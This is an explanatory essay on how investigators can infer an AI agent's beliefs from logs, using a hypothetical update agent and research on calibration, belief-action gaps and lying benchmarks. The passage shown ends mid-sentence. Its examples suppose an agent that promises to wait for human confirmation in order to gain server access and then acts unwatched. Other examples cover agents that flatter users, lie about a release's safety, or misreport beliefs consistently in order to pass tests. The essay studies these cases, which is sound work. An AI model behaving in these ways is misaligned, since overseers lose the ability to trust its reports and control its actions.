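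Suppose an operator tells the update agent to run a command that could damage a server. Let $x$ be the agent's degree of belief that the command is safe, $G$ the benefit of running it if it is safe, and $C$ the cost if it is not. An agent that weighs expected cost against expected benefit refuses when

$$(1-x)\,C > x\,G,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{C}{G} > \frac{x}{1-x}$$

If the agent is 60% confident that the command is safe, it refuses only when the harm from running an unsafe command is more than 1.5 times the benefit of running a safe one. At 90% confidence, the harm has to be more than 9 times the benefit. The single refusal in the log could therefore come from an agent with 60% confidence and a harm-to-benefit ratio of 2, or from one with 90% confidence and a ratio of 10. The refusal rules out some combinations, such as 90% confidence and a ratio of 5, but it isn't enough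 to determine either the confidence or the ratio.

Observing more commands helps only up to a point. Suppose the agent is equally confident that two commands are safe. It runs the first, where the investigator judges that damage would be 4 times as bad as refusing a safe command, and refuses the second, where the ratio is 10. By the investigator's ratios, the agent's confidence lies between 80% and 91%. If the agent counts damage twice as heavily as the investigator does, its own ratios are 8 and 20, and its confidence lies between 89% and 95%. The investigator cannot tell which range is right from more commands of this kind, because doubling both the weight on damage and the odds of safety, $x/(1-x)$, leaves every choice the same.

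### Interpreting a stranger

Davidson described a related problem in working out what a speaker's words mean, a task he called radical interpretation. Suppose a stranger looks out of the window on a dry day and sincerely utters an unfamiliar sentence. It could mean that the day is dry, or it could mean that it is raining and the stranger is mistaken. Davidson's remedy, the principle of charity, is to assume that the speaker is largely consistent and right about the surroundings, and then work out what the sentences must mean for that to be so.

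Lewis's version puts more weight on the person's history. The interpreter attributes the beliefs and desires that someone with that evidence and training ought to have, and expects those beliefs and desires to provide good reasons for what the person does. In 1973 Richard Grandy proposed a principle of humanity, under which interpreters attribute the attitudes they would have had in the speaker's place. Both principles allow the interpreter to attribute understandable mistakes.

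An investigator who reads an agent's log in English usually knows what the words mean, but still needs an assumption like the principle of charity to separate the agent's beliefs from its aims. If an agent deleted a database, an investigator applying charity would infer that it believed there was a backup, since that belief would have made the deletion reasonable. This is a fair first guess, but investigators come in after something has gone wrong, which is when it is least safe to assume that the agent was mostly right. Grandy's principle works better than charity if the log shows what could have misled the agent, such as a directory listing with a file named "backup" that turned out to be empty, but worse if the agent made a mistake that no person would have made in its place.

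### Why simplicity does not settle it

An investigator might hope to do without such assumptions by choosing the simplest explanation of the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this does not work. They divide a person into a reward function $R$, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner covers everything that stands between wanting and doing, including biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. The resulting behaviour is a policy $\pi$, so that

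$$p(R)=\pi$$

An observer who knew $\pi$ completely would know what the person would do in every possible situation. No log contains that much, and watching the person for longer would add nothing. Every reward function would still fit the behaviour, because for any $R$ there is a planner that ignores $R$ and produces $\pi$ anyway.

Such a planner looks contrived, and a preference for simplicity is the usual way to exclude contrived explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. By this measure, three contrived explanations are among the simplest:

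- The person wants nothing, and follows $\pi$ regardless.
- The person is perfectly rational, and wants to do exactly what $\pi$ prescribes in each situation.
- The person wants to do anything except what $\pi$ prescribes, and always picks the action they want least.

Any explanation that reproduces $\pi$ must contain nearly all the information in $\pi$, so none can be much shorter than $\pi$. Each of these three explanations adds only a few lines to $\pi$. A sensible explanation probably needs many more, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates, though Armstrong and Mindermann offer this only as a conjecture. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, and the effect appears to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which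 the sensible explanation is a single symbol.

They also show that any sensible explanation has an opposite of about the same length, in which the person has the reverse preferences and reliably acts against them. Their poker example shows how this ambiguity can extend to beliefs. Alice has a full house, which only four tens would beat. Bob is unlikely to hold the two tens he would need, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, judging by the cards, that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his manner that he has the four tens. Calling is sensible under both explanations, although they give her opposite aims and beliefs.

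The update agent's refusal can be read in the same two ways. The agent may want the server to keep running and believe the command would break it, or it may want the server to fail and believe the command would protect it. An investigator cannot determine what the agent believed about the command without establishing what the agent wanted.

### What narrows the possibilities

People still judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not learn these from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few would be enough to make it possible to infer motives from data.

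For a deployed model, some of these assumptions have independent support. Its developers trained it for certain purposes, and its system prompt usually describes its task. Investigators therefore have much better grounds for assuming that an update agent wants working servers than for assuming what a stranger wants. This assumption rules out the reading in which the agent wanted the server to fail, but investigators can't rely on it if they are trying to find out whether training gave the model some other aim.

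Observing an agent in varied situations helps when its belief is known in one of them. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest watching how a human player, Alice, plays when she knows Bob's hand. If she then folds whenever she would lose, she probably wants money. For the update agent, the investigator could look for a transcript in which conclusive test results came before the decision. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because it adds the assumptions that the agent has the same aim in both situations and acts sensibly on that aim.

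If the model is still available, the investigator can create the situation instead of searching for it. The investigator could give fresh instances of the update agent a command, with a note that it has failed in one of every five trials. If they believe the note, they assign a probability of 0.8 to the command being safe. The investigator then raises the possible damage step by step until they refuse. If they start refusing at a cost ratio of 4, the agent weighs damage as the investigator does, and its confidence in the two earlier commands would lie between 80% and 91%. If they start refusing at a ratio of 2, it counts damage double, and the range would be 89% to 95%.

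Such an experiment should change one factor at a time, which is hard to do with text. Moving the command from a test machine to the payroll server makes a failure more damaging, but it may also make the agent suspicious of the command. Fresh instances may weigh damage differently from the original instance, whose context could have included an instruction to be cautious.

Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking inside the agent. If Alice were a program with a step that estimated her chances of winning from the cards, she would be after the money. If that step estimated them from Bob's behaviour, and she called when the estimate was low, she would be after Bob. They add that this works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest, and the numbers inside a neural network are unlabelled.

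### From "said" to "believed"

An agent's statements raise the same problem as its other behaviour, because making a statement is also an action with an aim behind it. The update agent might write "this release is safe" in its log as a sincere assertion, presenting the claim as true and believing it, or it might write the same sentence for other reasons.

In role-play, the agent writes the line because a user asked it to play an overconfident engineer. The agent isn't asserting the line in its own voice, so the line is not evidence of what it believes about the release. The log normally includes the user's request, but if the software cut that request from a long conversation, the line looks like an ordinary assertion.

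A flattering agent writes that a release is safe to please a user who is proud of it. It would write the same thing whether it believed the claim, disbelieved it or had no view. An investigator can test for flattery by giving fresh instances of the agent the same conversation with the user's opinion reversed. If the verdict on the release also reverses, the original statement reflected the user's opinion more than any belief of the agent's.

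When an agent deliberately lies that a release is safe, it believes the release is unsafe and wants the reader to believe otherwise. A proven lie is therefore better evidence of belief than a flattering remark, because it shows that the agent believed the opposite of what it wrote. Proving the lie requires separate evidence of the belief, such as a private note or a command that makes sense only if the agent expected the release to fail.

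Philosophers study the link between assertion and belief through sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." G. E. Moore pointed out that both halves can be true together, yet nobody can sensibly assert the whole. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models recognise this. They gave 12 models sentences of this form, built from 200 simple claims and attributed to a woman called Robin, and asked whether what she said made sense. In one version Robin asserted the whole sentence. In another she read the first half aloud from a worksheet and added the second half as her own comment. The models accepted the sentence more often when she was reading aloud, by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and 40 when they did not. For a coherent control sentence, the increases were 6 and 15 points.

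The models therefore seem able to tell asserting from reciting. When Zheng and colleagues asked what Robin would say in various situations, three of the four model families mostly followed the rule that people assert only what they believe. If she had good evidence that a glass skywalk was safe but did not believe it, the models predicted that she would say it was not safe. But most models did not apply the rule consistently when inferring her situation from her words, and their written reasoning often mentioned Moore's paradox by name. These results concern a fictional speaker, so they do not show whether a model's own assertions match its beliefs. A model that has learned that assertions imply belief could also use this to mislead people.

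Even a sincere statement may not settle what an agent believes. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* discusses people who endorse a claim with complete conviction whenever they think about it, but whose decisions and automatic reactions conflict with it. It treats these as in-between cases, where it is not quite right to say either that the person has the belief or that they lack it. An agent that sincerely writes that backups are unreliable, but keeps deleting files as if the backups were sound, would be a similar case.

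### Keeping score of commitments

For some purposes an investigator can leave belief aside and track commitments, the claims and promises an agent has put on record. The philosopher Charles Hamblin set out a way to do this in 1970, and *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System* (Walton, 2011) describes and extends it. Each party to a conversation has a set of commitments, often called a commitment store. A statement enters the store when the party makes it, agrees to it, or makes or agrees to others that clearly imply it. It leaves when the party retracts it. Hamblin held that a commitment need not be a belief, although it can be a good sign of one.

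Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe developed more detailed rules in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), which Krabbe summarises in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (1999). They distinguish assertions, which a party must defend on request, from concessions, which the other side can use in an argument but the party doesn't have to defend.

The following exchange between the update agent and a maintainer is an illustration of these rules.

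| Step | Move | The agent's store afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent asserts that the release is safe. | The release is safe. |
| 2 | The maintainer asks why. | No change. |
| 3 | The agent answers that the release passed review, and that if it passed review, it is safe. | The release is safe. It passed review. If it passed review, it is safe. |
| 4 | The maintainer asks the agent to accept that the reviewers skipped half the tests, and the agent concedes this. | As before, plus the skipped tests (conceded only). |
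| 5 | The maintainer asks why passing such a review makes the release safe, and the agent retracts that claim. | The release is safe. The reviewers skipped half the tests (conceded only). |
| 6 | The maintainer asks again why the release is safe, and the agent retracts this too. | The reviewers skipped half the tests (conceded only). |

After step 4 the maintainer cannot demand that the agent prove the reviewers skipped tests, because the agent never asserted that they did. At step 5 the agent also withdraws the claim that the release passed review, without mentioning it, because under Walton and Krabbe's rules a party that withdraws one premise withdraws the other premises that supported the conclusion together with it. The agent remains committed to the conclusion until it withdraws that too, since it might have another argument for it.

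Krabbe distinguishes concessions that a party may withdraw freely, those it may withdraw only with a reason, and those it cannot withdraw within the same dialogue. An operator could reasonably treat a system prompt's standing rules as the third kind, so that the update agent could not withdraw them partway through a conversation.

A contradictory record causes less trouble here than in the logical reconstruction, because a commitment store can contain both a claim and its negation. In Hamblin's system, the other party can then use the "resolve" move to oblige the speaker to retract one of them. But if the log contains both an assertion of "the release is safe" and a retraction of it, with no timestamps to show which came last, the investigator can't tell whether the claim is in the agent's final store. A gap in the log may also hide a retraction, in which case an investigator who overlooks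 the gap will attribute to the agent a commitment it had already withdrawn.

### Commitments between software agents

Engineers who wanted programs from different companies to exchange messages had to decide what a message such as "inform" means. Early standards defined that meaning by the sender's beliefs and intentions. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) gives the main objection, that nobody can check whether a program complies with such a standard, because there is in general no principled way to attribute mental states to arbitrary software.

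In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh (1999) instead defines messages by the public commitments they create. He writes $C(a,b,g,\varphi)$ for a commitment by agent $a$ to agent $b$ within a group $g$ that $\varphi$ holds. When the update agent informs a maintainer that a release is safe, it takes on three commitments. The last column of the table below adds how an investigator might check each one.

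| What the agent commits itself to | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The release is safe. | Test the release. |
| The agent believes that the release is safe. | No reliable check from outside. |
| The agent has reason to know whether the release is safe. | See whether it opened the test results before it wrote the message. |

Belief still matters in this scheme because the sender commits to believing what it says. An insincere sender breaks that commitment even if nobody finds out. Singh notes that contradictory statements made at about the same time can expose insincerity, but in open systems one agent generally cannot safely determine whether another is sincere. An ordinary log is often most useful for checking the commitment about grounds, because it records what the agent had read.

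Some messages also change what the parties owe each other, regardless of what they believe. In an example from *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025), a seller's offer creates a commitment. When a buyer accepts, the buyer owes the price and the seller owes the goods. Singh compares this to raising a hand at an auction, which counts as a bid even if the person did not mean to bid. Similarly, if a company's procedures let the update agent approve releases, its message "approved" approves the release.

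This is enough to hold a system to its word. An auditor can establish from the messages alone what the agent had asserted when a maintainer relied on its claim, whether it had already retracted that claim, and whether it kept a promise. None of these findings requires a view about the agent's mind. The operator may be responsible for a breach.

An investigator cannot predict what an insincere system will do from its commitment store. Suppose two agents have both promised to install nothing until a person confirms. One intends to wait. The other made the promise to gain access to the servers, and will install the release as soon as nobody is watching. Their commitment stores are identical until the second agent breaks its promise. A long history of kept promises does not distinguish them either, if breaking those promises would have gained the second agent nothing. To predict which agent will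 install the release without confirmation, an investigator needs evidence of what each one wants and what it believes about being watched.

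## Experiments that infer belief from many answers and decisions

A single refusal is consistent with many combinations of belief and aim. Experimenters can narrow these down by putting the same case to a model repeatedly, stating the stakes in the prompt, and checking whether one degree of belief accounts for all the answers. Smolin and Wilder did this with nine language models, using the interpretationist test of whether attributing beliefs to a model successfully predicts its behavior.

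### Sixteen prompts about one claim

The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players with secret roles try to work out who the werewolves are, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read the materials of a social-science survey experiment and judged whether one version of the survey would produce a higher average answer than the other.

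For each case the model answered 16 prompts. These are the kidney versions:

| Number of prompts | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 | State the probability of disease as a number. |
| 2 | Choose one of five options, which run from "very unlikely" to "very likely" in one prompt and are ranges of probability in the other. |
| 1 | Recommend screening or not. |
| 4 | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3%. |
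| 4 | Accept or decline a bet that wins 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. |
| 4 | Screen or not, when missing a case costs 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as much as screening a healthy patient. |

The last twelve prompts express each of four thresholds in three ways. A ratio of $r$ to 1 corresponds to a threshold of $1/(r+1)$, so the bet that wins 9 points and the missed case that counts 9 times as much both imply 10%. Stating the ratio removes much of the ambiguity between what the model believes and how heavily it weighs damage, provided it follows the instruction.

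Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number $z$ lies behind all 16 answers to a case. This is the latent variable, the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease. One formula links it to the probability $s$ that the model states:

$$s\mid z\;\sim\;\mathrm{Beta}\big(z\phi,\,(1-z)\phi\big)$$

The beta distribution covers numbers between 0 and 1. Here its average is $z$, and $\phi$ sets how closely the stated probabilities cluster around $z$. If $\phi$ were 15, for example, a model with a degree of belief of 0.8 would state probabilities with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

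A second formula gives the chance that the model takes the action in prompt $j$ ($a_j=1$):

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)}{\Pr(a_j=0\mid z)}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\ln\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta_j>0$$

Together, $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ determine the threshold, the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to act or not. A larger $\beta_j$ makes the switch at the threshold sharper. Suppose $\beta_j$ is 2 and the update agent's threshold for installing a release is a degree of belief of 0.8 that the release is safe, or odds of 4 to 1. At a degree of belief of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, its odds of installing are $(9/4)^2$, about 5 to 1, so it installs 84% of the time. At 0.6, it installs 12% of the time.

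The formulas have to be this rigid because, with enough freedom in how $z$ relates to the answers, one number could encode any behaviour, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's contrived planners can reproduce any policy. Requiring $\beta_j$ to be positive means that a higher degree of belief always makes the action more likely.

### How well one number predicts

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formulas for each model on most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. On the test cases, they inferred $z$ from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. Their main measure was concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, counting only pairs in which the model's actual answers differed. Guessing would give 0.5.

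For the most capable models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90% of the variance in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower. They were more likely to act when the inferred belief was higher, but the relationship was weak and noisy, whereas the strongest models almost always acted once the belief passed a threshold. Allowing two latent numbers per case, or more flexible curves, did not noticeably improve the predictions.

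A log seldom contains the same decision in the same words many times, so the beliefs an investigator infers must carry over to new situations. Smolin and Wilder fitted a shared version of the decision formula to two of the three ways of stating a threshold and tested it on the third. They did the same with the three domains, and then combined the two tests. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked the decisions almost perfectly and explained roughly 60 to 80% of the variance. For weaker models, the predictions lost much of their accuracy.

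Fewer than 16 prompts may be enough to learn what a strong model believes. In the best models, the single stated probability achieved more than 90% of the above-chance concordance that all the other answers achieved together. In weak models, the stated probability summarized the model's belief less well, and that belief was only loosely related to the model's actions.

Weaker models also responded differently to prompts with the same implied threshold. They often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the action was a bet. Such a model might give an event a 60% probability and still decline a bet on it that pays 2 to 1, although the bet is favourable at that probability. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model can still have degrees of belief, but does not necessarily hold them as probabilities. An investigator might reasonably conclude from its log that it was more confident in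 one release than in another, but not that it gave the first an 80% chance of being safe.

Every prompt told the model to reason before answering. A capable model could therefore have worked out a probability while reasoning and applied the stated rule to it, and the strongest models behaved nearly as if they had. An interpretationist would still count the result as a belief. But the model may have formed that belief only because the prompt raised the question, and an agent working on another task might never have formed it.

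### Instances that reason differently

To see how much the reasoning itself matters, Smolin and Wilder chose 30 cases in each domain and two mid-range models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They had each model write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, without asking for a number. They then continued from each piece five times, asking for the probability, which gave 750 stated probabilities per model and domain.

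About half of the variance in the probabilities for a single case came from differences in the reasoning text that instances produced. Two instances with the same weights and the same facts could therefore hold noticeably different degrees of belief because their reasoning differed by chance.

They then repeated the prediction test with 20 pieces of reasoning per case. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict decisions that followed another, so instances of the same model shared much of their outlook. Predictions were usually better, sometimes much better, when the answers and the decision followed the same piece of reasoning. An investigator whose log preserves the facts an agent saw but not its reasoning can therefore recover what instances of that model tended to believe, but the logged instance's own beliefs may have been quite different.

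### Inferring belief from three logged responses

An investigator can apply the same method by hand to a small case. Suppose the investigator has narrowed the update agent's degree of belief that a release is safe to either 0.8 or 0.2, and considers both equally likely before reading the log. The log contains three relevant responses, and the investigator has estimated from tests on the same model how likely each one is under each degree of belief.

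| Logged response | Likelihood if the belief is 0.8 | Likelihood if the belief is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent installed the release on a test machine. | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| It told a maintainer that the release looked fine. | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| It declined to install the release on the payroll server. | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If the responses are independent once the degree of belief is fixed, the investigator can multiply the likelihoods in each column:

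$$\Pr(0.8\mid\text{log})=\frac{0.9\times0.8\times0.3}{0.9\times0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.3\times0.7}=\frac{0.216}{0.258}\approx0.84$$

The refusal counts against the higher degree of belief, but not by enough to outweigh the other two responses.

Smolin and Wilder's formulas make the same independence assumption. It is plausible for their prompts because each one contains the whole case, and the model can answer it without seeing the others. But in a transcript, the model reads its earlier responses before writing the next one. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes how a model's probabilities change as it reads its own output.

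Suppose the agent's own installation, already in the context, was the only reason it told the maintainer that the release looked fine. It would have written this whatever it believed, so the second response has a likelihood of 1 in both columns and provides no evidence about its belief. The probability then falls from 0.84 to $0.27/(0.27+0.14)$, or 0.66. If the agent echoed its earlier action half the time and otherwise answered from its belief, the second row would be 0.9 and 0.65, and the probability would be 0.73.

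Repetition makes the error far worse. Suppose the agent wrote "looks fine" ten times. If the investigator treated the ten statements as independent, they alone would give odds of about 18,000 to 1 for the higher degree of belief. If the last nine only repeated the first, the odds should be 8 to 3.

An agent that has written "looks fine" may also treat the release as safer afterwards because the sentence is now in its context. Its later actions would then be good evidence of a belief that the sentence helped create, but a poor guide to what the agent believed before writing it.

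### When stated probabilities and actions diverge

One stated probability carries a lot of information in strong models. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether an investigator can safely treat it as the model's belief. (Wilder is an author of both papers.) The researchers asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate context, whether they would diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The researchers also knew whether each patient had the condition.

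A stated probability ought to summarise everything relevant that the model could tell about the patient. Imagine that a model gives 100 patients a probability of 30% each and, when asked separately, diagnoses 40 of them as ill. If 30% was a complete summary, the disease should be equally common among those 40 and the other 60. If it is more common among the 40, the decisions drew on information that the stated probability left out. In symbols, where $a$ is the action, $\theta$ the patient's true condition and $p$ the stated probability, the requirement is

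$$a\perp\theta\mid p$$

meaning that $a$ carries no further information about $\theta$ once $p$ is known. Yamin and colleagues also required the model's choices to shift, as $p$ rises, towards actions that are more valuable when the disease is present.

Both tests work without knowing what the model values, but they require that the value of an action depend only on the action and the patient's condition, not on the evidence the model saw. Otherwise, a model that simply valued whatever action it took would pass. The tests also tolerate some randomness in the choices.

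The experiment covered four medical problems (heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children) and four models, counting GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and GPT-5 with high reasoning separately. All 16 combinations of problem and model failed the first test, mostly by modest amounts. Adding the model's action to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 5 to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, with wide margins of error, and by 15% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. On the second test, choices moved clearly in the right direction in nine combinations and clearly in the wrong direction in one.

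Some of the discrepancy may be measurement noise. If a model's answers scatter around a belief, its decision will provide information beyond any single stated probability. Smolin and Wilder's results fit this explanation. Once they accounted for the belief inferred from all 16 answers, the decisions of highly capable models added little information about the truth. But Smolin and Wilder used different models and cases, so the comparison is rough.

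*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found much larger gaps in seven models from 2024 and 2025. In the first experiment, the models estimated the chances of future events from the forecasting site Metaculus and then bet on them at the market's odds. Each model bet on the side favoured by its own estimate at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than not. A model might reasonably have moved its estimate towards the market's odds after seeing them, but that would explain a smaller bet, not one on the opposite side. Most of the models had handled a similar bet on a coin toss correctly, so they seem to have understood the task.

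In their second experiment, Pal and colleagues gave the models trivia questions and a search tool that always returned the right answer, and told them to search only if they were unsure. The models searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but sometimes didn't search even when it was near zero. In the third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. The models sometimes gave up answers they had been confident in, and sometimes defended answers they had not been confident in.

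A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence closely matches how often it is right. Better calibration was only weakly correlated with more consistent behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.17 across the experiments. A vendor's evidence that a model is well calibrated therefore gives an investigator little reason to infer the model's actions from its stated confidence, or its confidence from its actions.

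Pal and colleagues consider two explanations plausible: the usual ways of asking for confidence may not measure the quantity that guides the model's actions, or the model may have no single fixed confidence. The branching results suggest how both could be partly true. In one of their methods, Pal and colleagues read the model's confidence from a one-word answer, which leaves no room for reasoning. An instance that has reasoned about a bet may be in a different state. The newer models in Smolin and Wilder's experiment were also far more coherent, though they received all the evidence in the prompt.

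A model can also state the relevant fact correctly and still act against it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives three examples from a simple grid game in which gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then chose that direction. An investigator who inferred from such a move that the model believed the way was clear would be wrong.

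Other evidence ties stated confidence closely to action. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer a question, state their confidence, and then decide whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. This is encouraging for someone reconstructing a model's beliefs, because a model can act on a belief that is false.

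Beliefs can guide action without obeying the laws of probability. Yamin and colleagues found that models whose choices fitted their stated probabilities well did not necessarily give probabilities that were consistent with one another. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measured this inconsistency among probabilities by the profit a trader could guarantee from it. In 48 of 100 trials, contradictions among one model's stock forecasts would have guaranteed a profit of at least 0.1% of the stake.

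### Belief estimated away from pressure

An investigator may also suspect that an agent lied. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) estimates what a model believes by asking it when it has no reason to lie. Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and includes a prompt that gives the model some incentive to misstate it, for instance in a press statement.

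The procedure runs in these steps:

1. The model responds to the pressure prompt.
2. In a neutral setting, it answers a plain question about the same fact three times. If the fact is a yes-or-no matter, it also answers two indirect questions.
3. A second language model works out which version of the fact each response asserts.
4. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the belief, and a contrary statement under pressure counts as a lie. If they disagree or the model doesn't know, it has no belief on the matter and cannot have lied about it.

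Evasive answers do not count as lies either. Among models available in early 2025, the rate of lying on the main list ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Human checks agreed with the automatic result in 86% of 150 examples. The "no belief" category is a useful precaution for investigators too, because when fresh instances give conflicting answers to a plain question, there may be no stable belief for the agent's statement to contradict.

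The comparison works only if the pressure changes what the model writes without changing what it believes. Ren and colleagues therefore left out prompts that claimed to present new evidence, but a deployed agent's context is full of it. Suppose the update agent assured its manager that a release was safe, while neutral instances without access to the log answer that they cannot tell. The agent may have given this assurance to please its manager, or because it had read the test results. An investigator would have to keep the evidence in the context and remove only the pressure, which is difficult when one message contains both, such as "the board has seen the tests and wants this installed today".

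Ren and colleagues checked their labels by asking GPT-4o, after it had responded, whether what it had written was true. They asked in a way meant to release it from its assigned role, but note that a model may stay in the role anyway. GPT-4o's answers matched the labels in 84% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest.

### Applying these methods to a log

These experimenters chose their questions, but a log contains only what people happened to ask, and they rarely ask a working agent for a probability or offer it a bet. People also tend to question an agent when they are already worried. A maintainer's "are you sure?" is the kind of challenge that led Pal and colleagues' models to abandon confident answers.

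The log also lacks the hundreds of comparable cases that Smolin and Wilder used to learn how a degree of belief relates to each decision. An investigator can collect such cases from fresh instances of the same model, then apply the fitted formulas to the logged decisions. This is reasonable for a capable model, because the formulas transferred successfully to new framings and domains. But the transfer tests all involved one decision about one yes-or-no claim, and an agent's run may contain hundreds of steps that depend on one another.

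Follow-up questions can fill much of the gap if the original weights are still available and the log preserves everything in the context window up to that moment, including the reasoning. For the update agent, the investigator would cut the transcript just before the installation command and run copies of the model from there, so that no copy's context includes the outcome. One set of copies would state the probability that the release is safe, and other sets would face decisions with different stakes. The investigator should keep each copy's answers out of the other copies' contexts. Otherwise the answers would influence one another, and the investigator would count them as more independent evidence than they are.

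If the copies give a probability of about 0.9 and also accept risks that make sense only at about that probability, the original instance was probably in a state that would have produced the same answers. But it may not have been thinking about safety at all before it ran the command, because it never received the question.

If the model's reasoning is missing from the log, the investigator can have many copies of the model reason again from the text that remains. If their answers range from 0.3 to 0.9, the investigator should report that range, because an average would hide it. If the documents the agent read are also missing, the answers show only what the model tends to believe without them.

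These methods fail if the model deliberately misreports its beliefs and acts consistently with the false report. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated enough model could pass their tests this way. Follow-up questions are therefore more useful when the model has made an honest mistake than when the investigator suspects it is hiding something.

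## Contradictory answers and beliefs that change during use

On Monday morning the update agent tells one maintainer that a release is safe, and that afternoon it tells another that the same release is not safe. The log shows both answers, but it does not show whether the agent believed both, changed its mind or lied. The answers may have come from different instances, from one instance that read a failed test in between, or from a model that answers this question almost at random.

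At least eight causes can produce such a pair. Most of the checks below need fresh instances of the model that produced the log.

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | Give many fresh instances exactly the same text and count their answers. |
| Wording | Ask in several phrasings, many times each, and see whether answers differ more between phrasings than within one. |
| Deference to the user | Reverse the user's opinion and leave the evidence alone. |
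| An assigned role | Remove the instruction that set the role and ask again. |
| New evidence | Remove the document or test result that arrived between the two answers. |
| Accumulated context | Replace the intervening text with unrelated text of the same length. |
| Stored memory | Run the agent with and without its saved notes. |
| A new model version under the same name | Give each candidate version both contexts and compare the answers with the log. |

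Several causes may be at work together, so an investigator should change one thing at a time and then try combinations.

### Chance, wording and inconsistent probabilities

Chance is the easiest explanation to test. If fresh instances that receive the morning's text answer "safe" 70% of the time, two independent answers will disagree in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of pairs, and chance is enough to explain the contradiction. If they answer "safe" 99% of the time, only about 2% of pairs will disagree by chance, and something else probably happened between morning and afternoon. The 70% doesn't measure the agent's degree of belief, because a model that considered the release 70% likely to be safe might answer "safe" every time.

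Rewording a question can change the answer too, and some inconsistencies survive every rewording. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separated the two in seven current models using the law of total probability. For the update agent, the law requires that

$$P(\text{safe})=P(\text{passed})\,P(\text{safe}\mid\text{passed})+P(\text{failed})\,P(\text{safe}\mid\text{failed})$$

where "passed" and "failed" refer to the review. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation, compared the direct answer with the one calculated from the parts, and repeated some of the cases in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, equivalent to 6 or 7 percentage points near the middle of the scale. Most of GLM's gap came and went with the wording, so averaging several answers would shrink it. A substantial part of Gemini's stayed put. The most coherent models, GPT-6.1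 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, were off by less than 2 points on average.

The latent-variable approach treats scattered answers as noise around one degree of belief. If a model's direct answer to a question reliably differs from the one implied by its answers to the question's parts, the approach has a problem, because there is no single degree of belief to recover, however often the model is asked.

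In an example from *Dutch Books for Language Models*, a model put the chance that a stock's return would fall in one range at 40% and in the neighbouring range at 38%, but put the chance that it would fall in either range at 82% instead of 78%. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could increase such incoherence tenfold. An agent's context is full of such details, so two transcripts with the same relevant facts can easily yield incompatible probabilities.

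How often a model contradicts itself also depends heavily on whether it can see its earlier answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for probabilities of related events, such as an event and its opposite. When each question had its own conversation, the answers broke the rules of probability in more than half of the tests for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared a conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of the tests and Gemma 4 31B in one test out of 30. Contradictions between transcripts are therefore normal, and consistent answers within one transcript are weaker evidence of a settled belief than they look, because the model may have matched what it had already written.

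### Deference, roles and new evidence

Reversing the user's opinion shows whether the opinion affected the answer, but it may have affected it for a good reason. A maintainer who wrote the release knows something about it. *BASIL* (2025) therefore compares the model's new probability with the one that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own earlier estimates. Suppose the agent considers a release 60% likely to be safe. It also estimates that this maintainer approves 90% of safe releases and 60% of unsafe ones. After hearing that the maintainer approves, it should move to

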